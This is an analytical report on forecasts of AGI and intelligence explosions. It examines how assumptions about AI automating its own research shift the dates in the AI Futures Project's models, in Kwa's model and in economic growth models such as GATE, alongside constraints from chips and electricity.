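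TSMC is trying to expand faster. According to 张, it has almost 25 construction projects under way and plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. But TSMC expects the shortage to get worse in 2027, even after checking whether customers will have enough money and electricity to use the chips. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reported that supply would probably stay tight for about three years.

Electricity is another limit. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is short of power for its data centres rather than money or floor space. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it, so some companies generate electricity on site. Companies can also get more computing capacity from the same power supply by using more efficient chips. Nvidia's newest system produces 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as its predecessor when running models.

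Local opposition adds delays. It led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a news report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Money will also eventually limit growth, unless AI revenue keeps pace. If spending on AI hardware were 1% of the world's economic output and doubled every year, it would reach 64% after six years. Chip manufacturers must also decide how much to build years before they know the demand. Earlier in 2026, Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, according to Tom's Hardware. In October TSMC said it saw no sign of a slowdown, although technology shares in Asia fell sharply that day.

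Factories under construction should allow the supply of AI chips to keep growing quickly until at least 2028, but it is much less certain that supply can keep more than tripling every year.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

Slower growth in compute would make software a larger share of the remaining progress. The table shows the pace of progress if AI makes software improve 2.5 times as fast, where 1 is the pace before AI helped. It uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software and compute have each supplied half of recent progress.

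| Growth of training compute | Pace without AI's help | Pace with AI's help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 times |
| Half the old rate | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 times |
| None | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 times |

AI's help with research makes a bigger relative difference when compute grows slowly, but total progress is still slower than when compute grows quickly. A forecast that AGI will arrive late because compute growth will slow is therefore especially sensitive to assumptions about automated research.

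The table probably understates the effect of a slowdown in chip growth, because it assumes that software keeps improving at the same pace with fewer new chips, even though experiments need compute too. If the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, halving the growth of chips eventually halves the pace of software progress. The overall pace in the middle row then falls from 1.5 to about 0.9, slower than before AI started helping.

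Researchers may also have relied on larger hardware to find new ideas, which is one reason Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of the returns to research. They based the reduction on two measurements of image recognition, in which efficiency doubled every nine months overall but every 16 months at a fixed level of performance. If the same is true of today's models and compute stops growing, software would improve about 1.4 times as fast as before instead of 2.5 times, and the overall pace in the last row would fall to 0.7.

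The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it happens. If it comes before AI can do all the research, it delays full automation and probably AGI too. If it comes afterwards, companies can still run automated researchers on all the chips they already have, and a self-sustaining acceleration would continue.

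## How the assumption moves dates in scenario and timeline forecasts

Two forecasters who agree on how fast chips and benchmark scores have been improving can still differ by years on when AGI will arrive, because they expect AI to speed up its own development by different amounts. The best example is the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, whose members Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo have published their models since April 2025 and revised them several times.

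### The multipliers in AI 2027

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. To get dates like these, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* first estimates how long human researchers would need, without AI's help, to get from one milestone to the next. It then estimates a multiplier for each milestone, which is how many times faster AI makes software research.

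| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best human researcher's job, faster and cheaply | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

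If the multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as research advances, the first step, which is 19 years of human research, takes about three and a half months. The next step, which is 95 years of human research, takes about two months. If every multiplier were a tenth as large, the two steps would take four and a half years, and superintelligence would arrive in early 2032. The estimates of how long humans alone would take matter just as much. If the first step required 380 years of human research, the top of its range, it would take about six years with the original multipliers.

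Critics doubted that multipliers this large were possible. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers what a 2,500-fold speed-up might involve. AI could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less compute per experiment. In principle these gains multiply to 2,500, but any one of them would be remarkable. Extra labour alone probably couldn't achieve this. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.9, even unlimited labour makes research only 512 times as fast. The forecast therefore depends on AI getting far more out of each experiment.

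Other criticism concerned the date at which AI automates coding. The forecast allowed time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so AI reaches any required horizon by then, however short its horizon is today. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) considered the arguments for such a curve conceptually flawed. Lifland revised the model in response to feedback in May 2025, which lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly", according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. He updated it again in June, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied.

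### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old forecasts with a single model, which *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes in three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the length the forecasters think such an AI would need. Slower growth in chips and staff pushes the date back, while AI's help with research brings it forward.

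The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

In the third stage, AI does all the research. Faster coding helps less and less because experiments have to wait for chips, so a very fast explosion usually requires research taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute makes an experiment 1.3 times as valuable, while the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much research. If nothing else changes, the next doubling takes 92% as long as the last (1.2/1.3), and progress accelerates. If the two numbers are swapped, each doubling takes 8% longer than the last, and progress slows.

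In the new model with Lifland's parameters, improvements in research taste alone are enough to make each doubling of the research speed-up faster than the last in 38% of runs. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. With the median parameters of the *AI 2027* model, each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes six months in both models, a 32-fold speed-up takes 3.7 years in the new model and 1.4 years in the old one. The new estimate is based mainly on how quickly AI has moved from the bottom to the top of the human range on other skills, which may be a poor guide to how quickly its research taste will improve.

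The model's median run takes about five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. Both forecasters expected a faster transition, with personal medians of about 2 years for Lifland and 1.5 for Kokotajlo. Lifland raised the chance of getting there within three years from the model's 43% to 60%. He did so partly because the model omits AI's help with making chips and with the rest of the economy, and partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that the published forecasts of a fast explosion depend a lot on judgement.

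### Why automated coding moved years later

The new model also put automated coding later than *AI 2027* had. With median parameters, the date for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. If the old model assumes that time horizons grow exponentially, its date is September 2028, and the difference shrinks to a little over three years. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year change as follows.

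| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years later |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year later |
| Other estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year later |

Part of the first change corrected a mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. That assumption left out diminishing returns, which gradually eliminate the extra growth. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before it could do all the coding.

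So about three of the five years come from more cautious assumptions about how much AI labour speeds up research, if experiment compute counts as one of them. The assumption about whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder has a much larger effect. Thomas Kwa found that changing this parameter alone can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo tried a milder change, replacing faster-than-exponential growth with exponential growth, and his date moved five years, to 2034. Someone who expects automated coding soon may therefore believe in a steep benchmark trend rather than a strong feedback loop.

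### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa wanted a forecast that did not depend on time horizons. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and his simpler version, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight. If f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, L the number of human researchers and C compute, then

growth rate of A = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(−β)

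People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do 99% of tasks, the remaining 1% get 100 times as many people as before. But Kwa gives labour a small exponent, around 0.2 in the middle of his ranges, so 100 times as much labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast.

The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks at the start of 2026, and that efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, which makes effective compute grow 13-fold a year. With the middle values of his ranges, f would reach 99% in late 2031 even if research never sped up. His simulations give a median of 2032. Slower growth in chips and staff after 2029 seems to cancel most of the acceleration from automation.

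A forecast of almost complete automation in the early 2030s therefore doesn't require a strong feedback loop. Steady growth in effective compute is enough, as long as automation keeps rising with it. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. He built his own model in about 15 hours, though, and calls its inputs educated guesses.

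The model leaves out research taste as a separate skill, so it can't show the explosion that the third stage of the AI Futures Model tests for. It also leaves out any effect of AI on the wider economy, and in the model AI never automates the last fraction of the work. Kwa presents it as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast progress would be afterwards.

### The updates before November 2026

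The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier twice in the first eight months of 2026. The table gives the median dates for the automated coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change had little to do with research automation. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that time horizons had kept growing fast with newer models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

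In August the group added two methods that don't use time horizons, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer the second and give a simple version of it. They define the gain as the coding speed-up minus 1, so that no help counts as zero, and assume that it grows exponentially until AI makes coders 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up was 2 and that the gain doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 then takes about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

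The table shows how the date changes with the current speed-up. The lowest speed-up is near the top of the range from METR's troubled second trial, and the highest is the one Anthropic's staff reported. The shorter doubling time is close to what Anthropic's surveys imply.

| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | May 2029 | July 2028 |
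| 2 times | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 times | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The disagreement over how much AI helps individual programmers therefore changes the date in this forecast by up to 20 months. That is a lot for a company planning its safety work, but the shape of the time-horizon curve changes the date by two decades.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The new version of their model simulates the training runs that a company needs before it can use better algorithms, which makes very fast explosions less likely.

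In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the scenario's intelligence explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the group put the figure at 70–90%.

### After METR's report

Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). That speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before the update, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the chance of such a large speed-up by November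 was less than 4%.

In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now he and all his co-authors expected one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. That level of ability is a somewhat higher bar than AGI. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

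| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The labour speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of automated work at Anthropic keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
| The research gain per ECI point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

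The first three methods include no further acceleration from automation, yet two of them still give 2027. So the forecast changed mostly because of evidence that AI is already closer to automating research and is improving faster, and less because of a belief that the feedback loop will get stronger. The AI Futures Model does include further acceleration, but its date is only five to seven months earlier than the first method's, partly because the runs it keeps usually start with better research taste.

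The February date is the least convincing of these. The model gave what happened less than a 4% chance, so the few runs that match it may do so for the wrong reason. In the median matching run, AI's research taste equalled that of a typical human researcher by September 2026. But on *TASTE*, the test of choosing between research proposals, most leading AI models scored near chance. In the model, Anthropic's speed-up may therefore come from a skill that AI doesn't yet have. The matching runs also become slower if they have to fit an estimated speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

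The whole update also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If Karthik Tadepalli is right that extra research compute explains much of it, AI labour alone has made overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Tadepalli's second objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), matters more for AGI. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything as one more milestone of AI research. People with longer timelines usually dispute this step because they expect companies to need data from other fields. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

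This seems right, and it means that the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher has much better support than the one for general ability. Davidson separates the evidence differently. He updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks METR's report justifies shorter timelines and that people should have adopted them months earlier, but worries that some are now overreacting.

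### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra thinks it is a reasonable default that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves. If that acceleration compounds, her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, which she calls naive, implies a date of about November 2027.

How much progress the next year brings depends heavily on whether the pace keeps rising. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before. At a constant pace, the next 12 months would bring two years of progress at the old rate. They would bring 4.3 years if the pace doubles every six months, and 6.7 years if it doubles every four months. METR's public evidence shows that the pace rose, but not whether it is still rising or how quickly.

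Diminishing returns also work against compounding, because maintaining even a steady doubled pace requires an ever larger labour speed-up. The extrapolation assumes the compounding that people disagree about, so it is best read as a description of what would follow from a strong feedback loop.

### What a wider group of forecasters expected

These forecasts come from a small circle of people who often consult each other. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration.

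| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but barely changed the experts' estimate. METR concluded that seeing AI succeed at such projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. Whether research accelerates would remain an open question, since both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. The experts put its probability above 50% only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

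Both groups would have learned little from success on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, an existing benchmark, because many participants already expected it by 2027. Both thought that post-training was the most likely source of a rapid acceleration, and that the supply of computing power was unlikely to accelerate much.

The two-year period has to end before 2029, so it must begin by the start of 2027. A company that enters 2027 at twice its old pace would need to average three times the old pace over those two years. If its pace rose exponentially, it would have to reach about 4.3 times the old pace by the end of 2028. METR's finding at Anthropic therefore makes a threefold acceleration more plausible but does not come close to meeting the definition.

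METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, participants' answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this. So for some participants, the survey measured expectations about AGI as much as about research.

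### How much a delay delays

The same models can estimate the effect of a slowdown. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks but continued its research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests a six-week pause of this kind delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

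The estimate is so low because researchers keep finding better algorithms during the pause, which the company can then use in training. If all research stopped as well, the delay would be closer to the full six weeks.

Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested legally requiring 60 to 90 days.

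| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the explosion | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement in a model. The estimates also depend on a strong feedback loop, because a waiting period slows progress only to the extent that new models would have sped up research. If Naam is right that the loop is weak, AGI would be further away and the same rule would postpone it by much less.

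## How the assumption enters economic models of AI

Timeline models built on time horizons mostly take the growth of chips and spending as given. Economic models are meant to explain that growth by having better AI produce more output, part of which pays for more chips and research. Most of these models forecast world economic growth rather than the date of AGI, so an assumption about automated research can change their results enormously without providing much evidence about when AGI will arrive.

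### When automation makes growth explode

Cunningham and colleagues trace this literature to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. (Charles Jones also proposed the growth equation used in earlier sections.) The paper treats the economy as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over and shows that automation can produce either steady or explosive growth.

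In a simplified case, growth can stay steady as automation spreads. Suppose the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, machines do the automated ones at almost no cost, and workers move to the rest. Each time the human share of tasks halves, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, so output doubles. If that happens every 35 years, output grows by about 2% a year, however small the human share gets. Because the tasks that still need people limit output, growth explodes only if machines take over those tasks faster and faster, or automate them all.

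If machines can also do research, explosive growth doesn't require full automation. When owners of capital earn a third of all income, technology that is 1% better eventually raises output by 1.5%, because the extra income also pays for more machines. Growth then explodes if 1% more machinery in research eventually improves technology by more than 0.67%. The corresponding threshold for a software intelligence explosion on fixed chips is higher, at 1%, because income isn't reinvested in more chips.

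### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson applied these ideas to AI in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His model starts with an estimate, based on comparisons with the human brain, of the training compute needed for AI that can do every cognitive task. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks, including those in software and hardware research, as effective compute approaches that level.

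The main output is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's median was about three years. The interval depends mostly on what he called the "FLOP gap", the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the two points. (FLOP are the arithmetic operations that measure compute.)

Suppose the gap is four tenfold increases in effective compute, which grows tenfold a year, with half of that growth coming from software. Without research automation, crossing the gap takes four years. Now suppose AI takes over research tasks at the same rate as other tasks, and people move to the remaining tasks. The table overstates the effect of this automation because it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

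| Labour's share of research effort | Overall pace at 60% automation | At 90% automation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research automation | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 0.4 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 4.5 times | 2.5 years |

Automation brings the end point forward by nine to eighteen months. The gain is modest because most of the acceleration comes when little of the gap is left. A wider gap would give the feedback more time to take effect.

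### GATE has no switch for research automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* model has three modules. The first converts spending into effective compute. The second determines which tasks AI can do with that compute, and how many "digital workers" can do them. The third calculates the resulting output. An imaginary planner then divides the output between consumption and investment to maximise people's long-run welfare.

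In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at today's level until training runs reach a threshold, which comes from Davidson's FLOP gap. After that, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task. AI can also take over a task earlier by using more computation when it runs. In one example, using 100 times as much computation to run an AI has the same effect as making its training run 10 times larger, but the work then costs far more.

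Software research enters the model only as money:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, I is spending on software research, and θ (theta) sets the overall productivity of that spending. The exponent φ (phi) has the same role as β in the earlier growth equation. In the model, software progress also slows as efficiency approaches an upper limit. When efficiency is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, the same spending produces half the growth it otherwise would.

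In GATE, a dollar buys the same amount of research whether it pays a person or runs an AI. AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, so the model has no separate research feedback to switch on or off, and Epoch AI's main results don't compare automation dates with and without such feedback. The nearest substitute is to change λ, which Epoch AI suggests lowering to represent a human bottleneck. But λ stays constant within a run, so changing it can't show what happens as AI gradually removes the bottleneck. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes both GATE and Davidson's model as dividing AI research into tasks, but GATE's equations don't do this.

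GATE also leaves out AI's contribution to research in other fields. One reason is that, under many assumptions, including it would make output infinite at a finite date, and the planner's problem would be very hard to solve. Epoch AI acknowledges that the omission might make GATE's growth forecasts much too low.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* tests three model additions that slow growth: investors who are unsure how far automation will go, companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who can't change jobs when AI takes over their tasks. With all three, the modeled world economy still grows by 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks, and growth still explodes near full automation.

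The near-term forecasts are much less believable. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out GATE's default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027, which now looks certain to fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* concedes that some predictions are unrealistic, both because the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI and because the model assumes software alone can replace people in every task, when physical work would need robots. These errors reflect problems with the planner and the missing robots more than with automated research, but they are a reason not to take dates from GATE's default run.

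### Weak loops can add up

Davidson and colleagues built their 2026 model as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of further software improvement by 0.6%, and that the same is true of hardware. A steady growth rate requires a 1% increase, so growth in either sector would slow if it depended only on that sector's own improvements. But if a 1% improvement in each also raises the other's rate of improvement by 0.5%, a 1% improvement in both raises both rates by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

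Cunningham and colleagues apply this method to an AI company or the whole economy and find that acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1. In the table, a 1% rise in AI capabilities raises income by y% and algorithmic progress by a%. Capabilities rise by c% when algorithms improve by 1%, by t% with 1% more training compute and by d% with 1% more data. Algorithmic progress rises by e% with 1% more experiment compute and by k% with 1% more inference compute for research. The strengths in the last column are illustrative.

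| Loop | How it works | Formula | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms | a × c / β | 0.5 |
| Indirect economic | More capable AI earns money for training compute and data, which make AI more capable | y × (t + d) | 0.3 |
| Direct economic | More capable AI earns money for experiments and for running AI researchers, which improve algorithms | y × c × (e + k) / β | 0.3 |

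None of the loops could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they come to 1.1, above the threshold of 1. The core loop is a more general form of the αλ/β in earlier sections. An estimate below 1 for this loop therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion on fixed chips, but not self-sustaining acceleration in general.

The result is sensitive to y because both economic loops depend on it. If capabilities raise income only half as much, the total drops to 0.8. The reason the core loop is weak also matters. If ideas quickly get harder to find, β is high, and the direct economic loop is weak too. But if research is short of chips, e is high, and money for more chips speeds up research considerably. The compute bottleneck is therefore a stronger argument against an explosion with a fixed supply of chips than against one in which companies keep buying more.

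The formula assumes that compute and data grow in proportion to the income that pays for them. When chip factories are at full capacity, some of the extra spending only raises prices. GATE allows for this by making the cost of adding compute rise more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. A similar adjustment to the formula would make the two economic loops weaker over the next few years than the table shows.

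The condition also doesn't determine how fast any of this happens. Income can be a single company's revenue, and AI companies already use revenue to buy chips, so part of the economic feedback operates before AGI. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and leave them out of their main calibration partly for that reason. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65% and chip production about 80%. The loops most likely to sustain an acceleration also have the longest hardware lead times, so they add a lot to the chance of an eventual explosion but much less to the chance that AGI arrives within a few years.

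Delays also matter for the simulation in which the network model reaches infinite growth within six years. Toby Ord's Forethought paper points out that this could happen only if the time for each trip around the loop shrank rapidly towards zero, though growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a particular date. So six years is better read as the point where the simple simulation stops making sense than as a forecast.

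The economists Trammell and Korinek rank the loops differently in a review of this literature. They find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth, and that automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it by itself. This fits Erdil and Barnett's argument that ordinary work matters more than research for growth. A laboratory could still reach AGI sooner by automating research first.

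### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), written with Christopher Tonetti, Charles Jones returned to the tasks that resist automation. A "weak link" is a task that limits output however much the other tasks improve. Jones and Tonetti estimated from US data how much past growth came from replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. They then modeled continued automation in both production and research.

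Growth accelerates in the model, but very slowly. Output is only about 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would be without the acceleration. Even when machines do most tasks, the tasks that people still do limit output.

The models differ mainly in how long weak links last. In the simplified economy described earlier, output grows by 2% a year if the human share of tasks halves every 35 years, by 7% if it halves every ten years, and by 41% if it halves every two. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to past automation, which was slow. Davidson and colleagues also include bottlenecks but find that they do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

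| Model | What machines or AI take over | Can compute block research? | Effect on dates or growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) | Tasks in production and research | Not modelled separately; any task that resists automation can | Steady growth or an explosion, depending on the assumptions |
| Davidson (2023) | Cognitive tasks, including AI research | It can slow it, because experiments need compute | About three years from 20% to 100% automation |
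| GATE (2025) | Tasks in production only | No, because software progress depends on spending | 12% growth at 40% automation, even with the three additions; no run isolates research feedback |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Research in several sectors, and other tasks | Bottlenecks can, if automation is too slow | Infinite growth within six years in a simple simulation |
| Jones and Tonetti (2026) | Tasks in production and research | Not modelled separately; slow human tasks hold it back | Output about 4% higher by 2040 |

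The pace of past automation is a reasonable guide for jobs that need machinery, permits or customers' trust, but a poorer one for AI research, which companies have recently been automating much faster. Automation could change the economy slowly even if it changes AI laboratories quickly, so Jones and Tonetti's result is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. It would be much stronger evidence if the last human tasks in AI research, such as judging which ideas are worth a large experiment, also took decades to automate.
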